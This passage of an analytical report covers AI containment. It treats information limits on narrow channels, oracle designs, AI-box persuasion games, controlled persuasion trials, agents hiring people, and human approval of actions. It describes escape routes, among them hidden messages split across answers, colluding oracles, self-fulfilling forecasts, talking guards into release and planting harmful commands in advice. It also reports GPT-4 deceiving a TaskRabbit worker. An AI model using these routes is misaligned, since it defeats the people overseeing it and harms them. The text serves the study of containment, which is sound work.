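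Markets also reward owners for controlling their agents only when the owners would pay for the harm. Knight Capital, a trading firm that Gwern mentions, lost heavily when its software went wrong faster than its staff could find the fault, which gave its competitors strong reason to learn from the failure. A company whose agent damages somebody else's computers may pay little or none of the cost unless a court or regulator forces it to. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

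## How far a narrow output channel limits influence

Someone who can't check a system's goals may still be able to restrict its output, as the technician does by allowing only yes-or-no answers. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, gives exact limits on what any system can do through so few signals. These limits hold however intelligent the system is, so they are among the firmest guarantees about containment. But they limit how precise the system's influence can be, and imprecise influence can still do great harm.

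### Control with few signals

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published the oldest of these limits in the 1950s and called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose a regulator faces $V_D$ possible disturbances and has $V_R$ possible responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of outcomes that remain possible, $V_O$, satisfies

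$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}, \quad \text{or in bits} \quad \log_2 V_O \ge \log_2 V_D - \log_2 V_R$$

Doubling the number of responses can at best halve the number of possible outcomes. If the technician's accounting software can fail in 12 ways and a repair program has three commands, the software can still end up in at least four different states, however well the program chooses among them. The program would need at least 12 commands to restore the software to working order every time.

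The law depends on the assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A command that wipes the machine and reinstalls everything leaves it in the same final state whichever of the 12 faults it had, so one response is enough.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit on what a controller gains from its inputs. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy,

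$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has an entropy of zero. To control something is, at the very least, to make its final state less uncertain. Let $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ be the largest reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve without looking at the system first. If it does look, the reduction satisfies

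$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

Here $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the system $X$ and the controller $C$, the number of bits the controller's state reveals about the system's state. Each of these bits lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

In their smallest example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't read the switch achieves nothing, because the final state is equally uncertain whether it flips the switch or not. One that reads the switch first can flip it only when it is at 1, so the switch always ends at 0. The controller has gained one bit of information and removed one bit of uncertainty. If it had a reset button that set the switch to 0 from either state, it wouldn't need to read the switch.

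Restricting what a system can read therefore restricts how precisely it can steer outcomes, unless it has actions that lead to the same result from different starting points. Destructive actions are often like this. For example, an arsonist can burn down a library without knowing which books are in it.

The inequality also limits outputs. The controller's state can't convey more bits than it contains, so if only a "yes" or "no" reaches the world, the controller gains at most one bit per answer from everything it has read.

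Even one bit of information can have a large effect. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action lets uncertainty about a chaotic system grow, a controller must gather information at least as fast as the uncertainty grows. For a single variable whose errors double every two days, this minimum is only half a bit a day, though the controller would also need effectors strong enough to move the variable. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, does not cover controllers that have memory, learn or adapt, and leaves them to future work.

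Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked at the path from actions to the world. Their measure, empowerment, is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where $A$ is the agent's next sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a channel. It is the largest number of bits that the agent could transmit into the future by acting. In the original definition, $S'$ is what the agent's own sensors later register, but for containment the more relevant state is that of the outside world.

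A system whose answers go into a log that nobody opens has an empowerment of zero. If someone reads twenty yes-or-no answers from it, its empowerment is at most 20 bits, provided that the reader can notice nothing except the answers themselves. If the reader can also distinguish eight different delays before each answer, each answer may carry three more bits.

Empowerment measures how many different states an agent can bring about but not how much those states matter, so a switch for a lamp and a switch for a city's water supply each provide one bit of empowerment.

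### What the bits can select

Twenty yes-or-no answers have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, enough to pick one item from a list of about a million. Thirty-three answers have about 8.6 billion combinations, slightly more than the number of people alive, so they are enough to identify one living person from a list of everyone. At roughly one bit per character, which is within the range Claude Shannon estimated for English, a 3,000-character page of free text carries about 3,000 bits, as much as 3,000 yes-or-no answers.

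The gain from choosing the best option depends on how the options' values are distributed. Suppose people have drawn up 1,024 plans whose values follow a normal distribution, and a system can tell which is best. It needs ten bits to name that plan, which will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than a plan picked at random. With twenty bits it could name the best of about a million plans, but the average gain would rise by only about half, to about 4.9 standard deviations.

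If the values are heavy-tailed, a few plans are worth far more than the rest. For example, suppose the chance that a plan is worth more than $v$ is $1/v^2$, for any $v$ of at least 1. The average plan is then worth 2. The best of 1,024 plans is worth about 57 on average, or 28 times as much as the average plan, and the best of 1,048,576 is worth about 1,800, or 900 times as much. People who fund research or new companies often think their options look more like this than like a bell curve. A malicious system could use the same ten bits to name the worst plan on the list, so it can do only as much harm as the worst plan people have put there.

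Bandwidth therefore limits how finely a system can choose, but not how large the consequences of one answer are. If a drug company asks an AI whether to release a new medicine to ten million patients and follows its answer, one bit determines whether those patients receive the drug. The company's factories, and the doctors and pharmacies it supplies, carry out the decision.

### Predictions that make themselves true

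In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfect enclosure, so that the system inside can affect the world only by answering questions. They point out that it can still influence the world through its answers. The people outside want those answers so that they can act on them.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers restricting an oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which carry about 1.6 bits each. The oracle would then need much longer to persuade anyone of anything, although each further question would give it another chance to pass on a hidden message. A probability given to three figures would carry about ten bits, but people might then need fewer follow-up questions. The paper warns that an oracle with a narrow channel could still manipulate people through the content of its answers. It argues that limiting the input would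 help less, because a very capable system could infer a great deal from the questions themselves, and the people asking couldn't tell how much they had revealed.

A forecast can also change events without any hidden message. Suppose a bank has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if an oracle announces that it will survive, but is certain to fail if the oracle announces that it will fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. An oracle rewarded for each correct forecast does best by announcing failure, since that forecast is always right. It destroys the bank with one bit of output, and measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal anything wrong. Accurate forecasts could steer the point on Bengio's number line in the same way.

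Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs to deal with these incentives. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, tries to escape and could find an answer that would get it released if allowed to answer freely.

### An oracle scored only on unread answers

The counterfactual oracle may give answers of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. The procedure has four steps:

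1. People ask for a number $F$ that will become measurable later, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle outputs its answer $o$.
2. A random device hides the answer with some small probability, say one in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators switch it off. Only then does anyone read the answer.
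4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting the average value it really expects. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. If the profit is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 scores −25 on average, while an answer of 10 scores −50.

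The oracle's best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects $F$ to have if an erasure occurs and nobody reads the forecast. It gains nothing by persuading a reader, because its reward is always zero when someone reads the forecast. In the bank example, it would estimate the chance of failure if nobody read its forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody read the forecasts, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When the forecasts were public, investors and customers reacted to them, and each company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, if a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, it earned 7.8.

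With training, the network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on public ones. An accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5, but the design deliberately gives up this accuracy.

A counterfactual oracle therefore cannot help with questions about what will happen after people read its answer. A city could ask it how many people would die in a flood without its forecast, but not how many will die once the city has acted on the forecast.

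It also can't usefully answer a question if nobody could score the answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, doctors would test the treatment without having seen the answer. If the result takes thirty years to appear, the scoring system has to keep running that long.

People also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and base its answer on a world where people read the second one's answer. With an erasure rate of one in a hundred, a city would therefore have to accept that one urgent question in a hundred will go unanswered.

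The scheme also assumes the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system or predict when an erasure will happen. If it knew people were about to read its answer, it would have no reason to prefer the true one, because every answer would earn zero reward. Above all, the scheme assumes the oracle cares about the reward its designers chose. If training has left it with some other goal, a reward of zero won't stop it from pursuing that goal through answers people read.

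### An oracle that picks from a list

The low-bandwidth oracle earns rewards for answers that people read, but it can choose only from a fixed list. People draw up the list beforehand and leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. Alternatively, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Once the oracle picks an answer, people read it, act on it and see what happens. They then reward the oracle for that answer alone and end the episode.

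For a list of companies, the question might be whose shares will perform best over the next week. One suitable reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of companies on the list and $r(o)$ is the place in the ranking that the chosen company actually reached. In a list of 101 companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the winner, 0.5 for naming the company that came 51st and 0 for naming the last.

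An oracle's reward must not extend over several questions, because an oracle that cared about its future rewards could spread a dangerous message over a series of individually harmless answers. Several oracles could also do this together. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can judge the halves only together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

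Armstrong and O'Rourke don't explain how to find the length of the shortest dangerous message. Setting a low limit to be cautious rules out useful answers. Five bits are enough to identify the best of 32 options, which is on average about 2.1 standard deviations better than a random pick if the options' values are normally distributed.

The list doesn't protect against self-fulfilling predictions. If the oracle names an obscure company, investors may buy its shares and make it the week's best performer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst for a low-bandwidth oracle, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They recommend questions whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had stayed silent, such as which city will get the most rain tomorrow.

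Some questions have no obvious way of scoring the answer. If people ask which research project will succeed and then fund only that one, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two, even if people judge that difference subjectively. This makes the oracle useful for many more questions, but it rewards the oracle for what people do and feel after reading its answer, which the training rule for Scientist AI forbids. Safety then depends entirely on the list of answers the oracle can choose from.

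### Whether a safe channel can be useful enough

Both designs become safer by excluding questions people would like to ask. Yudkowsky thinks this conflict between safety and usefulness is the central difficulty of confining AI. *Boxed AI*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopaedia to which he was the main contributor, describes the task as finding a channel that can't be used to manipulate the operators but provides information important enough to be "pivotal or game-changing". He claims that nobody knows of such a channel, but he doesn't claim that none can exist.

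His example is an oracle that only certifies proofs. People choose some theorems in advance and state them in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for almost all ordinary mathematics. The system searches for proofs inside its enclosure. A simple program there checks every step, and the only information that leaves is that a given theorem has a proof. Arbital's entry says this could plausibly be done safely, but that there is no known way to save the world with it.

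The channel is attractive because the system can't use it to certify a statement that the axioms refute, as long as the checker works and the axioms are consistent. The system can only withhold proofs, but this still gives it some choice. If it can prove twenty theorems, it can certify any of 1,048,576 selections from them, and every certificate will be true.

The example may understate how useful certificates could be, because proofs also apply to software. "This program never lets one customer read another's records" can be a theorem if engineers define the terms precisely. An oracle that certified such statements for operating systems and banking software could help rule out many kinds of break-in, and nobody would have to read anything it wrote. This would be commercially valuable and might make other AI systems easier to contain. But a certificate covers only what people thought to specify,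 and if the program is faulty, the lack of a certificate doesn't show engineers how to repair it.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

An OpenAI release in October 2026 was close to a test of how much proofs are worth by themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results that an unreleased model had produced using, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the 722 manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

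The manuscripts are ordinary text, so the channel was far wider than the one in Yudkowsky's example. But some come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, this is about 156 of the 372.

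For the others, readers have to rely on the written argument, and some of those arguments soon proved wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two more that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI told reporters that it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's November report credits outside experts.

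Seven weeks after the release, it was still unclear whether most of the unformalised results were correct. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof. Checking them is slow because each needs a specialist. The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof.

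Even when a computer accepts a Lean proof, the informal proof it was translated from may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The theorem is true because the expression equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, but the faulty proof squared the wrong factor. Astra found the right factors and wrote a correct Lean proof, which the computer accepted. Someone who knew only that the check had succeeded might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

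Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the solution that OpenAI had announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

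This matters for containment because a certified theorem can come with a hundred pages of uncertified prose. To get the safety of Yudkowsky's oracle, people would have to discard the prose and write, or at least carefully read, the formal statement of each theorem. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical language when it translates a text. Their result concerns texts in general, so it doesn't prevent people from checking one short statement themselves.

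People would also have to choose the theorems. According to Infobae's November report, several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model influenced which parts of mathematics people spent the autumn examining, as well as what they learned.

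The work needed to make an answer machine-checkable varies a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that the written proof could cite but the Lean library didn't yet contain. For Navier–Stokes, however, OpenAI said that the model needed about 88 hours to find its solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

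The certified results are good evidence that a very narrow channel can be valuable. Mathematicians value a reliable "proved" beside a question that has been open for decades, even if they never see the argument. None of the results is close to pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense, although OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* notes that new mathematics may have a wide range of applications. The manuscripts therefore don't refute his claim. They also provide little evidence about safety, since nobody has reported any sign that the model was trying to manipulate its readers.

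Applying a result would often require a wider channel than certifying it. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. A certificate for the disproof would establish that faster algorithms exist, but a company that wanted to use one would need the algorithm itself. It would have to run code from the system it was trying to confine or from somebody who had understood the system's proof.

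On the same day, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and, according to Hindustan Times, wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, everyone else has about one bit of information and no way to verify it, so mathematicians can't yet build on the result.

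## People as the means by which a confined system acts

An oracle has no tools of its own, but it can act through people who do. If a company's technician types in every command the model recommends, the company's computers end up in the same state as if the model had typed the commands itself. People may act for a confined system because they asked for its advice, because it persuaded them, or because somebody pays them to carry out its instructions. Each case requires different things of the system and the person, so a precaution against one may not prevent the others.

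### Advice, persuasion and pay

Giving advice is the least demanding way for a confined system to act through people. It works if the system is right often enough for people to rely on it and the person asking has the power to act on the answer. A technician who asks how to repair an accounting server already intends to follow a good answer, so the system doesn't need to persuade them. The technician also can't check everything, or there would be little point in asking. If the recommended repair includes a command that opens the server to outside connections, the technician may run it along with the rest. The main limit on the system is that people choose the subject, so a model that answers questions about accounting software has few chances to influence a city's water supply.

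Persuasion is harder because the system has to get people to believe or do something they otherwise wouldn't. It needs enough space to make its argument and a reader who keeps reading. The reader must also be able to do what the system is trying to get done, which is why discussions of confinement usually involve a guard who can release the system.

A paid worker only has to believe that the money will arrive, and need not know what the task is for or that software ordered it. But the system needs money, a way to contact strangers and a way to check whether they did the work. When the technician's model can give only yes-or-no or written answers, it has none of these unless the technician supplies them.

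Training staff to refuse an AI's requests protects against persuasion much better than against advice. Staff could protect themselves from an oracle's advice by ignoring all of it, but then they would have no reason to run the oracle.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a confined AI would be harmless because they would refuse to let it out. He offered a bet in which he would play the AI in a private text chat, the other person would play its guard, and the guard would collect $10 if Yudkowsky failed to persuade the guard to let him out. Nathan Russell took the bet in March and David McFadzean took it for $20 in July, and both let him out.

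Those two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set for anyone who wanted to repeat the test:

- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and wins only if the guard knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI.
- The guard must keep talking for the agreed time but may refuse for any reason, or for none.
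- One guard decides alone, has full authority to release the AI and may not consult friends.
- If the guard tests one of the AI's claims, the AI player decides how the test comes out.
- Neither player reveals what they said unless both agree.

His policy was to play only people who wanted to confine superhuman AI and said they could not imagine how it might persuade them. Others then offered him stakes of thousands of dollars, though they seemed to him more curious than convinced. By his own account, he played three of them, beat the first, lost to the other two and then stopped playing.

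Justin Corwin played the AI in another 26 games. According to AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Corwin approached his guards and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's guards had come to him. The entry gives no separate score for Corwin, but reports that he and Yudkowsky between them persuaded guards on many occasions, though not all.

The AI-box games show that words alone can change a determined guard's mind. Yudkowsky's supporters argue that if a person can win, a far more intelligent system should win more easily. The games give little support to that inference, because a human played the AI in every one. They measured how persuasive Yudkowsky and Corwin were with people who had agreed to play and knew that giving in would not release a real AI. Even if Yudkowsky's five games had been a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from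 about 15 to 95 per cent.

Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts of his AI-box games, so outsiders can't rule out that a guard gave in for a reason that exists only in the game. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In a mailing-list message from the same period, he distinguished the test from role-playing, where both sides should have a fair chance. He wrote that if the AI player had turned out to have no chance at all, that would have been a fair answer to his question.

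The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half and calls it surprising that the player could wear down the guard's commitment in a few hours, when the guard can win by saying no. It says Yudkowsky, if he were in prison, would be very unlikely to persuade a guard to release him in that time. That seems right for a few hours, but prisoners have sometimes managed it over months. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a New York prison with tools smuggled in by an employee who had grown close to them.

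The rules also make the guard weaker than a real one would be. A real organisation could give the decision to a committee, which the rules forbid. It could also test a proposed cure on patients, but in the game the AI player reports the results. If a guard asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

The rules also overstate the guard's success. The AI player hasn't won if the guard accepts a complex blueprint or grants a limited internet connection, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape. *I played as AI in AI Box* describes a game that the AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes of what felt like dealing with a bureaucracy. By then the guard had granted access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to continuous video from people's phones, and had released the AI's nanobots into the atmosphere. These events were imaginary,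 but they illustrate how a guard can refuse the one forbidden request and still do nearly everything else the system proposes.

### Persuasion in controlled trials

Researchers can now test AI persuasion with an actual AI, thousands of participants and a comparison group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026 by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data.

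In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a human, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions.

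| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average, compared with the control group. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

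To close the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. This improved their results by one point, too little to distinguish from chance. But slowing the AI down eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, and the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace, about 55 words every minute and a half. They attribute its usual lead to delivering far more information than a person can type.

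In the fourth experiment, participants who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Participants gave about 7 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Earlier trials of AI conversations had followed people for only one or two months. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about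 four and a half months later.

The trials are strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled strangers in short text conversations. However, the participants were paid volunteers, and many took part in several sessions. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people a reader already trusts, such as friends, doctors or coworkers, might do better than the strangers they hired. The six models they tested are no longer the most capable, so these figures could understate what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

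### From a donation to a broken rule

Persuading a participant to move a slider by 13 points doesn't automatically mean that an AI could persuade a guard to release it. The participant loses nothing, while the guard breaks a rule, probably loses a job and may endanger other people. Even when little is at stake, a change in opinion may not bring a change in action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier trial on political actions, such as signing petitions, in which the AI's effects on what people thought and on what they did could be uncorrelated.

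The donation experiment is a closer comparison, because participants gave away real money. But a guard either keeps the rule or breaks it, so the most relevant figure is the share of participants who gave anything. The AI raised that share by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. Much of its advantage came from larger gifts from donors. Persuading a willing person to do more may be easier than persuading an unwilling person to start.

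Participants who changed sides on a policy resemble a guard in a different way, because they started out opposed. But they hadn't promised anyone to stay opposed, and nobody had warned them, as security staff would be warned, that their partner would try to win them over. Such a warning may help less than one would hope, because participants were poor judges of what they read. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its statements that were false. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

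Averages can also understate the risk, because a containment scheme can fail through a single conversation, whereas a charity cares about the total raised over a thousand. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of getting a guard to break the rule in any given conversation. Over a hundred independent conversations, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. A trial that enrolled 50 guards for one conversation each would probably record no guard breaking the rule.

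A better test would use trained staff who have a written rule, face a real penalty for breaking it and cannot tell which requests are part of the experiment. Companies already run similar exercises with fake emails that ask employees for passwords. Researchers could randomly assign staff to receive requests from an AI, requests from a skilled person or ordinary work messages, then count how many people broke the rule and how long it took. The length of contact would matter as much as the sample size, because 14-minute conversations between strangers are weak evidence of how someone would respond to an assistant they have used every working day for a year.

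### Agents that hire people

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, in a test before its release, got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The testers had set up the situation, and the worker didn't know that the request came from a machine. People still cite the case as a warning, but by 2026 an agent could get help from people without hiding that it was an AI.

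RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, opened on 1 February 2026 and had 130 applicants by the next morning. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents hire them to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Workers receive cryptocurrency when they finish. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cited the platform's count of more than 776,000 sign-ups.

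People who sign up to work for AI agents don't necessarily complete any jobs. Early in the year, Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, counted some 70 agents and more than 70,000 registered people, and noted that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. An errand to collect a parcel for $40 attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

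The company has since described more substantial work on its profile on the site of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. This includes collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment in which an AI manages a laundromat. The company, which had three staff, presents these projects partly as a way to learn how agents spend money, coordinate workers and recover when something goes wrong. Because the profile is advertising, it is better evidence that such work takes place than that it goes well.

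These services weaken the limits on what software can achieve without a body, because a system that can post a job no longer needs a robot arm to move a parcel or inspect a building. JURIST notes that an agent on the platform usually works for a company or developer, which gave it an account and money to spend, so the agents haven't obtained these means against anyone's wishes.

Hiring people online takes internet access and a way to pay them. A confined system has neither, so isolation blocks hiring more firmly than it blocks persuasion or advice. A system with internet access needs a different limit, such as a spending cap or a rule that a person must approve every payment. Workers offer little protection, because someone paid $20 to photograph a warehouse can't easily tell whether the client wants to rent it or rob it. This is also true when the client is human, but a human has to find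 the time to recruit and instruct each worker, while one agent could deal with hundreds.

### Protecting the reader

An organisation can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to agree before a system gains new access. If each of three people would wrongly agree 10 per cent of the time, and they decide independently, all three would wrongly agree only once in a thousand cases. But their decisions probably wouldn't be independent, because they would read the same messages from the same system. If half of each person's mistakes come from arguments that would convince anybody, the chance that all three are wrong is about 5 per cent, and adding more people hardly lowers it.

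Adding people can even increase the risk if each of them can release the system alone. If three people decide independently and each has the same 10 per cent chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game to test this, in which every member of a committee can free the AI but may do so only if all agree, and left it for others to play. Engineers can avoid the problem by requiring several keys, so that no one person can release the system.

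In Yudkowsky's untested version, the AI may also talk to any committee member in secret, and members may report the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely. If private contact is banned and colleagues can see every message, they don't have to rely on such reports. A system then can't tell two people different stories without somebody noticing, and an employee who has become attached to it has less chance to hide this. The ban takes more of people's time, and it works only if somebody reads the messages.

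Requiring a system to answer in a fixed form gives it less room to argue. The slowed-down AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 at full speed. The researchers changed speed and length together, so their result doesn't show which mattered more. Limiting both removed the AI's advantage over trained people, though it still persuaded as well as coached champion debaters. A form that allowed only the name of a faulty component and a command to repair it would leave almost no space for persuasion. It could still carry a harmful command as easily as a useful one, so the technician would still need protection from bad advice.

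Withholding information about the reader is a weaker defence, at least against ordinary attempts to change someone's opinion. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials were talking to strangers and were still more persuasive than everyone they were compared with. In a 2024 trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, described by Nieman Lab, each participant explained in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the AI started from that explanation. The trial didn't isolate how much this information helped. Keeping personal details out of a system's files does make some things impossible, such as threatening an employee's family by name. But those details are harder to keep from the system when the same people use it every day, because their questions reveal a good deal about them. Rotating staff and deleting the system's record of earlier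 conversations would help, though both would make the system less useful for long projects.

Delay is promising because the effects of persuasion fade, but ten months is too long to delay most decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect remained after a day or a week. Even a short delay would give coworkers time to object and staff time to test the system's claims, and a guard in Yudkowsky's game could not count on either.

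Advice calls for a different precaution because the technician is supposed to follow it. The most dependable precaution is to limit what the technician can do. If the technician's account allows repairs to the accounting software but not changes to the company's network settings, the technician can't open the network, however convincing or harmless the model's advice looks. A colleague with the necessary access could still open it, but the model would have to reach that colleague through the technician, who would need to explain the request to someone who had not been part of the conversation.

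## Human approval as a limit on action

Limiting what the technician's account can do protects the company from bad advice. In the approval arrangement, the model's commands run on the computer, so the company also relies on the technician to refuse harmful ones. Approval restricts the model only if the technician can recognise a harmful command and is paying enough attention to notice one.

### Before, during and after an action

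People can oversee a system at different points:

- Under approval before each action, nothing takes effect until a person accepts it.
- Under supervision with the power to interrupt, actions take effect immediately while a person watches and can stop the system.
- Under review afterwards, a person examines a record of what the system has done.

Suppose the model issues a command that will delete a million customer records over an hour. A technician who has to approve the command can save all of them. A technician who is supervising might notice after twenty minutes and save two-thirds. A technician who reads the log the next morning can still prevent a repeat, but the company needs a backup to recover the records. If the technician falls asleep, no commands run when approval is required, while all of them run under supervision.

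### The conditions for effective approval

Approval constrains a system only if the person sees the action, understands its effects, has time to consider it, has the authority to refuse it and is willing to do so. A technician reviewing a system's commands might meet all of these conditions for one command and hardly any for the next.

| Condition | Deleting one log file that has a backup | Installing 3,000 lines of new payment code |
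|---|---|---|
| Sees the action | The command names the file | The screen shows every line, but the code's behaviour depends on many other files |
| Understands its effects | The technician knows what the file is for | The model has read more of the software than anyone in the company has |
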